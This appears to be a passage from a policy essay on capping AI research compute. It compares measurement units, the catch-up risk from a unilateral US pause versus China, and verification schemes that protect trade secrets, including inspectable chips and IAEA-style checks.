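A cap on a share of compute needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether a company complies. Suppose a company uses half its H100s for research with 16-bit arithmetic and half to serve customers with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Research then takes 50% of the chip-hours but a third of the operations, so the company would violate a 40% cap on research if compute is measured in chip-hours but not if it is measured in operations.

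SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues object that a developer can pick the method that gives the lowest research share, and that developers with more types of chip have more choice. Dean and Larsen would instead count chip-hours, adjusted for the quality of each chip, and require companies to publish the conversion rates. Adjusted chip-hours are a better basis for a cap because they measure the equipment a company devotes to research rather than the precision of its arithmetic.

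Regulators would still have to set the rates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) proposes that accounting standards leave little room for gaming, work the same way across companies and countries, and avoid discouraging safety work. The last principle is a good reason to exempt the safeguards that check for misuse, as Dean and Larsen do.

### Rivals abroad

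American limits would not bind Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to be worldwide, and expect most governments to follow if the United States and China agree.

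The AI Futures Project believes that limits on American companies would be worthwhile even without a treaty. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months. They expect that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could also speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so racing ahead may simply give China better models. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the lead.

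The argument about security is persuasive, but the estimate of a year is a guess, and a government might not notice in time that it had lost its lead. Leicht considers a complete halt a blunder for a related reason, since a country that stops may have to resume later from a worse position. A moderate cap carries less of this risk but gains less time.

### Trade secrets and control over chips

An inspector who can verify a training run could also learn how to copy it. Shavit's design limits what inspectors see. The chip gives them only a hash, and the recomputation can take place on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors don't see the data or the parameters. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can remove the storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site. Dean and Larsen's auditor would need much wider access to the logs, but the public would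 see mainly totals. Their scheme also leaves out the text of conversations that a company has promised its customers not to keep.

If companies have to release all the code from their safety research, they may avoid using their best methods in safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The August proposal would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold details, but the auditors would make sure that the company published anything that improved capabilities.

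None of this removes the risk entirely. Ansari doubts that perfect privacy and perfect verification can be achieved together, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspections under their treaty might leak sensitive information. They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

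Chips that a foreign government can switch off are harder to justify. The United States dominates chip design, and few countries would want to depend on its permission to run their own data centres. Under one proposal, a chip's licence could be renewed only if all or most of a group of governments approved, but nobody has worked out the details. The IAEA inspects a country's reactors with the country's consent and reports what it finds, but it can't turn them off. A treaty on training could work the same way, with checks that detect violations but can't disable anything.
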